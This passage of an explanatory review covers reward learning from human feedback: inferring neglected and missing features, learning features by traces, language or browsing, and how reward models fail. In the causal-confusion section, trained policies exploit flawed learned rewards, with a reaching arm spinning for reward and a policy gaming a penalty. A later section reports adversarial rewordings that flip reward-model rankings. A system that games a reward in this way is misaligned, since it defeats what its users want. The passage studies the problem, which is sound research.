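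When a user didn't mention a feature, Peng and colleagues swapped its two values between the options the user saw. They also considered replacing it with every possible value, but this would treat the feature as irrelevant in general. Swapping is safer because someone may ignore a small difference in height between two mushrooms and still refuse one the size of a tree. It also helps when the options are equal on an important feature. A user comparing two movements that both keep a cup upright has no reason to mention the tilt, and swapping two equal values doesn't teach the learner that tilt is irrelevant.

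The researchers tested the method on mushrooms with six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. The true reward depended on all six features, three or one. With simulated users who gave perfect answers, the full method learned a more accurate reward from fewer examples than comparisons alone in all three cases. Using only the feature preferences or only the swapped examples also helped, though less. The gain was largest when few features mattered, which makes sense because more features were then available to swap. When all six matter and the user names them all, there are no unmentioned features for the method to learn from.

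Ordinary descriptions are messier than a list of features. In a second test, Peng and colleagues used people's written descriptions of their flight preferences and had GPT-4 identify which of eight features each description mentioned. Across 20 rewards, the full method still learned faster than a method that used only comparisons.

They then ran an experiment with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Participants learned to read a reward function, calculated how tasty each mushroom was, and answered 30 queries. The full method again learned best, particularly when the reward depended on few features. People who answered its questions did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, and did not take significantly longer. People who gave feature preferences without descriptions found the task harder and took longer.

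The results on effort are hard to interpret. As the paper describes the conditions, people using the full method answered the same feature questions as the group that struggled, and also wrote descriptions. With 12 people in each group, differences between the participants could account for the results. The experiment also gave everyone a precise reward and trained them to apply it, so they knew which features mattered. Someone describing their own taste may forget to mention a feature that matters, and the method would then generate comparisons that teach the learner to ignore it.

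### Finding the features that a user neglected

The same problem arises when people teach by demonstration. If someone guides a robot past a laptop at a different distance each time, they may not care about the distance, or they may care but have been concentrating on keeping the robot's cup upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to tell these cases apart. They call a feature underspecified if the user cares about it but the feedback so far contains little information about their preference.

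Their model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ).

When a user pays no attention to a feature, their β for it is near zero, so every value of the feature's weight fits the demonstrations about equally well. A standard learner, which assumes one β for all the features, would conclude from the same demonstrations that the user doesn't care about the feature.

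The method infers which features a demonstrator neglected from how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady if they are controlling it. But some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to different combinations of features. These simulations show how much each feature typically varies when someone controls it and when nobody does. The method then compares the real demonstrations with both patterns and selects the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variation.

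The number of possible feature sets grows from 16 with four features to more than a million with 20, so a language model first removes irrelevant features. For each feature, such as the distance from a coffee cup to an apple, it judges whether a typical person would expect clearly bad results if the robot ignored that feature. This also keeps the robot from asking about features that vary because nobody cares about them.

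Low variation can be misleading too. If every demonstration happens to take place far from other people, the distance to them may hardly vary even though the user never thought about it. Merker and colleagues note that training conditions can leave a feature underspecified in this way, but they test for features that vary a lot.

After the robot identifies a neglected feature, it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. The learner then uses a high β for that feature and a low β for the others in the new demonstrations, and does the reverse in the original ones. Each set therefore mainly affects the weights on the features the user was probably attending to.

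Twelve people tested this approach by guiding a robot arm that carried a mug. The researchers told them all four goals of the task. Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot either named the neglected feature, showed a movement based on what it had learned so far, or gave no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available movements, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.016 after the robot showed a movement and by 0.018 without guidance.

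These differences came largely from how the learner weighted the demonstrations. When it gave all features the same β, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it assumed in every condition that people had attended to the neglected feature, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The main benefit of naming a feature may therefore be that the learner can infer what the user was thinking about. People did change their demonstrations somewhat, letting the other features vary more. After watching the robot's own movement, they often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

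Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, probably because people still had to guide the same arm along the same kind of path. Participants did not clearly prefer explanations either. Five liked them best, five preferred seeing the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test what happens when its diagnosis is wrong.

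### Turning the diagnosis into better questions

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for a user who has already found the task difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published later in 2026, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose preference queries, so the user only has to pick between two movements.

The robot first forms a belief about the weights from the demonstrations. Ordinary active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions, would start from this belief. But the demonstrations may have produced a confident belief about a feature that the user neglected, and the robot would waste its first questions correcting that belief. The new method represents the robot's belief as a bell curve over the weights and, before the robot asks anything, adjusts the curve according to how well the demonstrations taught each feature.

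The table shows the edits with invented numbers, where ± gives the spread of each bell curve.

| Feature | Diagnosis | Belief from demonstrations | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | Well taught | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 (kept) |
| Distance to person | Underspecified | 0.1 ± 0.1 | No preferred value (flattened) |
| Distance to apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.11 (shrunk towards zero) |

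The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop. It discards its belief about the weight on the person feature, so that the user's answers alone will determine it. The apple feature had gained some weight by accident, perhaps because the demonstrated paths stayed away from the apple, and the edit moves this weight to zero. The language model classifies each feature ten times, and the more often it classifies the apple as irrelevant, the more firmly the edit sets the weight to zero. In the example, it did so nine times. With ten out of ten, the spread would have been 0.10, the same as for the well-taught feature.

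The robot then chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Suppose it considers two sets of weights equally likely. If one set implies a 95% chance that the user prefers movement A and the other a 5% chance, the answer provides about 0.71 bits of information, where one bit would identify the correct set with certainty. If both sets imply the same chance, the answer provides no information about which set is correct, even when that chance is 50% and the robot cannot predict the answer. After the edits, most of the uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the most informative pairs of movements tend to differ in those features.

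The robot can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. When the learner interprets the answer, it sets β to zero for every other feature. If the user does focus on that feature, the answer is easier to interpret, because differences in the cup's height or tilt can't have influenced it.

Merker and colleagues simulated one scene with a coffee cup near a laptop and another with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each had four features that mattered and four that didn't, and the ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of the features that mattered. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief gave a reward 13.0% better than ordinary active learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the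 distance to a person and the direction the utensil pointed.

A version that only shrank the weights on irrelevant features did better than ordinary active learning but worse than the full method. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from discarding misleading beliefs about neglected features. But if the robot wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and does worse until the answers make up for the loss.

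In a user study, 12 people answered ten questions about a coffee-carrying robot in each of two tasks. They used four versions of the system, with and without the edited belief and with and without explanations. Both additions improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each helped about equally on its own, and together they helped more than their separate effects combined. With explanations, people found the questions easier and their purpose clearer, and the average workload score fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100.

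A simulated demonstrator, rather than the participants, provided the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The study therefore shows that a correct diagnosis is useful for choosing questions, but not how often the robot would reach one from real people's demonstrations. Participants also did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally.

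Explanations that narrow people's attention can eventually make the reward worse. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward then declined as the robot asked more questions. The answers increase the weight on the named feature without showing how to balance it against the others. The method also limits the sum of the squared weights to 1. For example, the correct weights might be 0.7 for the distance to the laptop and 0.7 for the distance to the person. If the answers push the weight on the person up to 0.9, the weight on the laptop can be at most 0.44. The robot then gives up too much clearance from the laptop to stay away from the person, and more questions about the person alone won't fix this.

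Merker and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a robot could begin with narrow questions and ask users to consider more features once it has learned about the neglected one. The decline did not prevent explanations from helping in the user study, where people answered only ten questions per task. The comments about balancing suggest that people may also have kept the other goals in mind despite the instruction.

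The researchers also had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. After ten simulated answers, the edited belief produced paths that kept the knife away from both. Ordinary active learning left the knife closer to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected. But when the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, the methods produced similar paths. Careful selection helps most when informative comparisons are rare, and here the available movements pointed the knife in so many directions that even randomly chosen pairs often showed the user a useful difference.

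### Moving the object instead of the robot

In all these methods, the user still reacts to movements in which several features may change together. Ngui and colleagues propose keeping the movement the same and letting the user change the scene. The robot's planned path plays repeatedly in a virtual environment while the user moves objects until the path is acceptable. If the user drags the laptop out of the way, the robot's speed, posture and path length don't change, so the correction can't be about any of them.

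Their system, FERRET, learns from a series of states that runs from unacceptable to acceptable, such as the positions of the laptop as the user moves it away. It trains a neural network to reproduce this order, on the assumption that the unwanted feature weakens at each step. The researchers adapted the technique from earlier work in which users moved the robot to teach it features it didn't have.

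To learn from the movement of either the robot or an object, the network needs information about their relative positions. One version of FERRET, the relational model, receives the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, along with the object's type and properties such as whether it is fragile. Moving the laptop left therefore changes these inputs in the same way as moving the hand right. Another version, the graph model, represents the hand and the objects as connected points and learns which relationships matter. It can also represent relationships between two objects, such as an open cup beside a laptop.

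The most revealing test placed a harmless cup next to a laptop that the robot had to avoid. When the robot moved away in the training examples, it moved away from both objects at once, and every model marked the area around both as undesirable instead of learning that only the laptop was the problem. When only the laptop moved in the examples, the relational model learned to avoid the laptop itself. The graph models marked too large an area around the laptop, as they had in a simpler test without the cup.

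The graph models were better at learning a preference that depended on what the robot was carrying. The robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but could ignore it when the cup was closed. The examples varied the robot's position but not the scene, and half of them showed that the robot's position made no difference when the cup was closed. The graph models learned almost perfectly to ignore the laptop in that case. The relational model also distinguished open cups from closed ones to some extent, but the earlier method could not because its inputs did not include whether the cup was open.

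Editing the scene rules out some explanations of a correction but not all of them. A user who moves a laptop away from the robot may also move it away from a cup or closer to the edge of the table. Users also can't edit the scene to show that the robot should move more slowly or hold its elbow lower, so Ngui and colleagues intend scene edits to complement corrections of the robot. The researchers generated all the training examples themselves and could make sure that each one illustrated the intended preference. Users' edits may not always illustrate a preference as clearly, especially if they tidy up other objects along the way. The researchers plan a user study to find out when people would choose to correct the scene instead of the robot.

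## What happens when a feature the user cares about is missing?

Most of the methods so far adjust the weights on features that a designer chose in advance, and no designer can foresee everything a user will care about. If a robot measures only distances and the user wants it to keep a cup upright, no weights can express that preference. This mismatch between the features a reward model can use and those the user cares about is called feature misspecification.

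The user's corrections still change the weights on the features the robot does have. Suppose a robot can learn only a weight on the cup's height above the table, and the user twists its hand to stop the coffee spilling. The twist also lowers the hand a little, from a height of 0.5 to 0.4. With the basic update and a step size of 1, the weight on height falls by 0.1. The robot now carries the cup lower, which the user didn't want, and the cup is still tilted. The next twist may happen to raise the hand, which moves the weight back. In their 2020 work on physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues showed this on an arm that could learn only about its distance from the table. As a person kept trying to straighten a coffee mug, the arm learned unintended weights on table distance, and its path began to oscillate.

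Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. A robot can assign a probability to every setting of the weights, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so evidence against one setting shifts probability to the others, even when none of them describes the user.

### Checking whether the known features explain a push

Designers usually fix the rationality coefficient β, the assumed reliability of a person's feedback. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate it for each correction and treat it as a measure of confidence. A low β means the correction makes little sense as an attempt to change any feature in the robot's model.

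The robot estimates β by comparing the push with the easiest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table will probably push straight down. A push that goes mostly sideways and lowers the arm only slightly is an inefficient way to lower the cup, so the person probably wanted something else.

The comparison doesn't require the robot to know the weights. All pushes that produce the same feature values earn the same reward from those features, so they differ only in effort. If λ is again the cost of effort, the model makes the probability of a push proportional to exp(−βλ‖push‖²). After an approximation for the alternative pushes, the logarithm of the probability is

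−βλ(‖push‖² − ‖easiest push‖²) + (k/2) log β + a constant,

where k is the number of directions in which a push can act, one for each joint. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = k / [2λ(‖push‖² − ‖easiest push‖²)].

Suppose an arm has seven joints, λ = 1, and the user's push has a squared size of 4. β is 7 if the easiest equivalent push has a squared size of 3.5, but only 1 if that squared size is 0.5, which happens when most of the user's effort didn't change the known features.

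The robot then scales its update by q, the estimated probability that a feature it has can explain the push:

new weights = old weights + η × q × [φ(corrected) − φ(original)].

With q = 1 this is the basic update, and with q = 0 the weights stay the same. In the example above, a q of 0.1 would change the weight on height by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

To calibrate the conversion from β to q, the researchers recorded twelve people who each pushed the arm to change a particular feature, then calculated β as if the robot had or lacked that feature. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to change a missing feature still noticeably changed the known ones, so the basic update would have learned from them. Because people often change several features by accident, the robot calculates a separate β for each feature.

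In the main study, twelve people corrected a robot arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the arm's reward model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the arm's movements closer to the desired ones than the basic update did (p = 0.001), and the weights moved around less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was included, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure, so the extra caution seems to have done little harm.

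Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes and less need to undo their corrections (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the arm as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This is unsurprising, because ignoring a push meant to correct the cup's tilt protects the other weights but leaves the cup tilted.

### When β misleads

A low β can mean that a feature is missing or that the user was careless. The formula measures only how inefficient a push was, and a tired or clumsy person may push inefficiently to change a feature in the robot's model. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

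A robot can have the right feature and still be unsure what a person wants, even when the person demonstrates carefully. In one test, twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table while trying to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best possible demonstration dropped to the table at once and then moved along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as one normally would. The robot's formula rated this as a poor attempt, so a single demonstration could leave the robot unsure. All twelve demonstrations together were enough to identify the feature.

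The opposite mistake occurs when a missing feature happens to vary with a known one. The researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every setting of the weights. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person wanted to keep the cup away from the laptop.

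Giving the robot more features makes it more likely to explain a correction with the wrong ones, since some combination of them will probably fit any single correction. A larger and more varied set of corrections would help, because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit them all, but the user has to provide them.

A robot with a low β can ignore the correction or stop and ask for clarification. Ignoring it is reasonable if the user was clumsy. But if a feature is missing, ignoring the correction means the user will have to repeat it every time.

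### Teaching the missing feature by hand

Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), first published in 2021, lets the user teach the robot a new feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe an extended version. Suppose the robot has no feature for distance from a laptop:

1. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the robot's estimate of β falls below a threshold.
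2. The robot asks for feature traces. The user places its hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until the distance seems comfortable. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions.
3. A small neural network learns to calculate the feature from the positions of the robot and the objects.
4. The robot adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero.
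5. It returns to the original push and uses it to update the new weight.

A trace says nothing about the exact value of the feature at any point, only that it falls along the way. Asking for exact values would be much harder on users, who are unreliable at putting numbers on such things. For an earlier state s and a later state s′ in the same trace, the network φ predicts

P(s has the higher value) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(φ(s) − φ(s′)))).

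This is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to a feature instead of a reward. The training loss sums −log P over all such pairs, so it is small when the feature falls steadily along every trace. A second term pushes the prediction towards one half whenever the network compares two starting points or two end points, so that all traces tend to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. If a trace has to begin or end partway through the range, the user can give a percentage.

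Each trace provides many comparisons because any two of its states form an ordered pair. The traces in one set of experiments averaged 31 states, which form 465 pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs that match starts with starts or ends with ends. But the pairs overlap heavily, so they contain far less information than 4,650 independent answers would.

When experts provided the traces, four were enough to learn distance from the table or from a laptop fairly well. A more complicated feature, which penalised the hand for being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, for passing between them, needed more traces. The network also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained it on one or the other.

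The researchers then asked twelve people with technical backgrounds to teach three features, with ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. One commented, "With manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier." Even so, the errors in their features were much closer to those of experts than to those of an untrained network. The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can identify a missing feature themselves. Some features, such as comfort, may also be hard to trace because it is not obvious where a trace should start and end.

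To test whether the new feature improved the reward, Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations. The network received the raw positions as well as the features the robot already had. In three tasks, each with one feature missing, FERL's reward was closer to the true one with any number of traces or demonstrations up to ten. The network's reward did not improve steadily with more demonstrations and depended heavily on which ones it received. FERL still did better when it used features that participants had taught by mouse, even though the network learned from expert demonstrations on a real arm. However, experts provided the corrections that set FERL's weights.

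FERL can make a wrong diagnosis more burdensome for the user. If the user was merely clumsy, a low β leads the robot to ask for ten careful movements to teach a feature it already has. The researchers suggest checking whether the new feature explains the original correction, or showing the user what it does, before the robot accepts it.

### Adding features by language

Saying "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" is much quicker than tracing a feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, uses such sentences to edit the robot's list of features. The method, FLEX, makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

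1. Add: a language model judges whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to calculate it.
2. Generalise: the model looks for a broader intention behind the complaint. It might replace distance to the laptop with distance to any electronic device, so that the robot will also avoid a phone.
3. Mask: the model removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

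The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. FLEX uses words to decide which features matter and movements to decide how much.

The researchers compared it with three alternatives in a simple grid world, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model throughout. Each column of the table covers a situation that required a particular edit. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

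| Method | Add | Generalise | Mask | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a full list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One prompt for the whole edit | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The method in the third row used the same language model as FLEX but did not divide the task into steps. Its scores were erratic. It scored 0.64 when it only had to add a feature and 0.99 in another situation that required adding one and removing one. Newer language models might need less guidance.

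In another test, the researchers gave a simulated arm five corrections in a row, with different objects on the table each time. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The alternatives got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they picked up features irrelevant to the task. The researchers designed the sequences to require every kind of edit at some point, which favours a method that can make all three.

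Twelve people then typed corrections to FLEX and two of the alternatives. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intentions than the method that only adds features (p = 0.006) and the one that only removes them (p = 0.031), but not significantly easier to use. As in most of these studies, the researchers chose the preference and showed participants the movement to aim for.

FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but may fail for personal or unusual ones. A model can guess that someone who protects a laptop would also protect a phone, but it has less basis for guessing that someone wants only the laptop protected because the phone is already broken. FLEX also does not use what a sentence implies about weights. "Stay even further away from the laptop" names a feature the robot may already have, and the word "further"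 has no effect.

The mask could create the problem FLEX is supposed to solve if it removes a feature the user cares about but didn't mention. This seems to have been rare in the five-correction sequences, where the reward continued to work on earlier tasks. People with less predictable preferences may be a harder test.

### Learning features from choices and browsing

A robot can also learn a new feature without asking anyone to describe or demonstrate it. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) did this with ordinary preference queries about a simulated car. The reward had four hand-written features, for lane position, speed, heading and collisions. A neural network supplied a fifth, and training adjusted the network and the weights on all five features together to predict the driver's answers.

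Fifteen licensed drivers answered 100 queries each, of which 70 were used to train the network and 30 to choose between training runs. On 75 further queries, the extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best.

It is unclear whether the network found a missing feature. One driver's learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, although heading was already among the hand-written features. The network may partly have corrected the shape of an existing feature, which helps prediction as much as adding a missing one but is difficult to explain to a user.

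In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) use what people do while they browse. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. For each signal, such as "searching", participants chose a video, a sound and a head movement from a database of thousands. The interface displayed up to 100 options at once, and people tried the ones that interested them on the robot and ignored the rest. Each person made about 73 tries, averaging 9 seconds each, whereas answering a question with three options took 27 seconds.

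The method, CLEA, assumes that two behaviours someone tried from the same list have more in common than either has with one they ignored. It trains a neural network to turn each behaviour into numbers that serve as its features. Each training step takes two behaviours from one group (tried or ignored) and one from the other, and adjusts the network until the two from the same group are closer together, by a set margin, than either is to the third.

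Learning features from people's browsing can separate behaviours that are physically alike but mean different things. For example, the robot Kuri moves its head in much the same way to express fear and excitement. A network that learns only to reconstruct the movements would give both similar features, but people's browsing may show that they treat the two differently. However, the learned features have no names, so a robot could not ask a user which one mattered, as it can with speed or distance.

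### Does learning features first save data?

Bobu and colleagues argue that a robot needs less data if it first learns the features and then learns how to combine them. A robot learning from demonstrations has to infer both at once, and many different rewards can explain the same few demonstrations.

FERL's hardest test started with no features. To learn a reward with three features, FERL used up to ten traces per feature and three demonstrations, while the network that learned directly from positions used up to 30 demonstrations. At those limits, someone had to guide the arm 33 times for FERL and 30 times for the network. FERL still needed fewer recorded states, about 1,100 compared with 1,900, because traces averaged 31 states and demonstrations averaged 64.

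When experts taught the features, FERL learned more accurate rewards overall than the other network. It also produced better paths when the reward had two or three features (p = 0.0097). When distance from the table was the only feature to learn, the other network's paths were just as good. When the features came from the people who had used a mouse, FERL had no significant advantage. This comparison favored the other network, which again had expert demonstrations from the real arm. But the same people's features had been good enough when the robot lacked only one, so errors probably add up when it has to learn several.

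Dennler and colleagues tested the idea on 42 new people, who each ranked ten sets of five behaviours. A reward model learned from most of each person's rankings and predicted the rest. One version used features learned by combining CLEA with training to reconstruct the behaviours. Another learned each person's reward directly from the raw videos, sounds or movements. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted which of two behaviours the person preferred, where guessing would score 0.5.

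| | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| With CLEA features | 0.973 | 0.940 | 0.971 |
| Directly from raw data | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.569 |

Learning without features nearly failed for head movements, where the large network overfitted each person's few rankings. For videos and sounds, it did almost as well as CLEA and better than using features from networks trained only to reconstruct the behaviours. Learning features first can therefore make results worse if the features don't reflect what people care about.

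The result for head movements is also weaker evidence for CLEA than it looks, because features from a random, untrained network predicted people's choices about as well as CLEA's did. The direct method's main problem was probably that it had too much to learn from each person's rankings, a problem that any fixed set of features would have solved.

CLEA's features were more clearly useful in a simpler reward model, a weighted sum of only eight features. Dennler and colleagues measured how closely the estimated weights matched the person's favourite behaviour, averaged over 100 comparisons, where 1 is a perfect match. For head movements, CLEA scored 0.284 and the random features scored 0.003. CLEA's score is still far from perfect, but a small linear model like this is the kind that can learn from a handful of corrections.

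The saving also depends on earlier users providing the data. The first 25 people browsed for about 11 minutes each, or four and a half hours in total, before the other 42 ranked anything. Those 25 were customising their own robot, so the browsing was not extra work for them. But a person teaching the only robot of its kind would have no earlier users' browsing data to use.

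## Why can a reward model fit all its feedback and still be wrong?

A reward model can include every feature the user cares about, fit all the feedback and still reward the wrong behaviour. Sometimes several reward functions fit the feedback equally well and differ only in situations the user never saw. In other cases, the learning method relies on a wrong assumption about how people's feedback relates to what they want.

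### Rewarding something that accompanies success

Suppose a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and the spoon stayed in front of the person's face in every movement the user has compared. The robot measures the spoon's position in centimetres in front of the mouth, so positions behind the mouth are negative. The correct reward is minus the spoon's distance from the mouth, but the reward model could instead learn minus the position. Both rewards rank positions in front of the face in the same order, so both fit all the user's comparisons. But when the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is −10 and the learned reward is +10, which is higher than the 0 it gives for reaching the mouth.

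This is an example of causal confusion, in which a reward model learns to reward something that merely accompanies what the user values. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this error in a simulated feeding robot, as they report in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They also studied a two-jointed arm that had to reach a target and a robot that had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program compared the movements using a known true reward, so the researchers could check what the reward model had learned. For each task, they trained a small neural network as the reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to find a policy that scored highly under that model.

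| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning found behaviour with a high learned reward, so it did not cause the failure. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, the first policy scored −27 and the second scored 129.

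The accuracy figures looked good because the new comparisons involved the same kinds of movement as the training data. The policy could try other movements, and in the reaching task the arm folded up and spun. Faster movement had coincided with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. A weight of 0.1 adds at most 0.2 to the reward at speeds between 0 and 2, but it adds 5 at a speed of 50.

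The reaching policy improved greatly when the researchers removed irrelevant features such as joint speed, and it did worse the more of them they left in. Removing such features didn't help the feeding robot, whose main error concerned a relevant feature. In the scratching task, which was harder still, the network had all the information it needed about contact, force and movement but never learned to combine it. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers added a ready-made feature for whether the robot had scratched the itch, which supports the case for teaching features separately.

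Noisy answers also made the policies worse without lowering the reward model's accuracy. In one test, a simulated user who followed the Bradley–Terry model answered wrongly about 3% of the time, and collecting more of this user's answers appeared to make the policy worse. Hiding relevant information hurt performance even more. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% of the time when it couldn't. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

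Collecting new feedback on the current policy may not correct a reward model's error by itself, even though a user who sees an arm spinning will object. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten movements from the latest policy, added comparisons involving them to the data, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds the policy still performed poorly. Each round updated the existing network only briefly, and a longer or differently designed process might have worked.

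They also tried subtracting a penalty for straying from the training data, much as developers do with language models. This made matters worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

### Choosing comparisons that separate the explanations

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to study the problem when all the movements have already been recorded. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which an agent can get by standing still anywhere. The other three tasks have misleading patterns in the training scenes. In one, the agent has to fetch a key, and most keys are yellow during training but can be any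 colour afterwards.

Their remedy, IMPEC, builds a ranking of movements. It picks the movement whose rank should be most informative about the reward, then finds that rank by collecting comparisons with movements already ranked. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, so the ranking also provides comparisons that nobody had to make. A ranking of 30 movements without ties gives 435 pairwise comparisons.

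With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks. In one task, which involved avoiding lava, the averages were 17.7 and 8.7. The evidence is fairly weak, because each average comes from only five runs and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in just one task. In another test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times (p = 0.08). In the lava task, the ordinary method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300.

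Two other methods that chose informative questions but didn't build a ranking were not reliably better than the ordinary method. But one wrong answer can put a movement in the wrong place in a ranking and generate many false comparisons, and Chen and colleagues tested IMPEC only with fairly accurate answers. Users also can't rank movements that aren't in the data. If no recorded agent stopped away from the goal, no ranking can show that calm water is not what the user wants. A user who could correct the agent when it stopped in the wrong place would provide the missing example.

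### Rewording an answer can reverse its ranking

Reward models for language can rely on accidental patterns in wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from a project at ETH Zürich, tested how easily rewording changes which of two answers scores higher. The researchers took pairs of answers from Anthropic's harmlessness data that a reward model had ranked the same way as human raters. They calculated which words most affected the scores and had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword those parts without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking reversed.

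Rewording reversed the ranking of the two answers for 41.0% of the pairs with one recent reward model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter version, and for 37.8% with a smaller one. In one pair, a user says they feel much better when drunk. The better answer suggests deep breathing or mindfulness instead, and the worse one says it is glad the user enjoys drinking. After rewording, the worse answer scored higher, although the advice was the same.

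Ordinary rewording would reverse fewer rankings, because this method searched for changes that reversed them. But reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, so a policy could find the same weaknesses during training.

In another test, the researchers added a warning to the better answer, such as that it might be harmful, and an endorsement to the worse one. This reversed 36.0% and 33.1% of the rankings. These reversals are less clearly errors, since a human reader might also think less of an answer that ends with such a warning.

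The researchers then looked for signs of the problem inside the reward models using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For the larger Skywork model, a classifier using these features distinguished reworded pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Anthropic's Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier was probably relying partly on GPT-4o's style.

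Correcting the scores was harder. One method learned an adjustment from the sparse features. It restored the right ranking for 81.3% of the pairs with added warnings and endorsements, but for only 20.5% of the reworded pairs. Another method suppressed the features that rewording had activated. It restored the right ranking for 29.5% of the reworded pairs, but reversed about 14% of the rankings that had been right.

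### How accurate must the model of the person be?

Learning what people want from their feedback requires an assumption about how their wants affect their behaviour. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a slightly wrong assumption can harm learning from demonstrations. They compared the assumed behaviour with the person's real behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both give every action the same probability and grows as they differ more.

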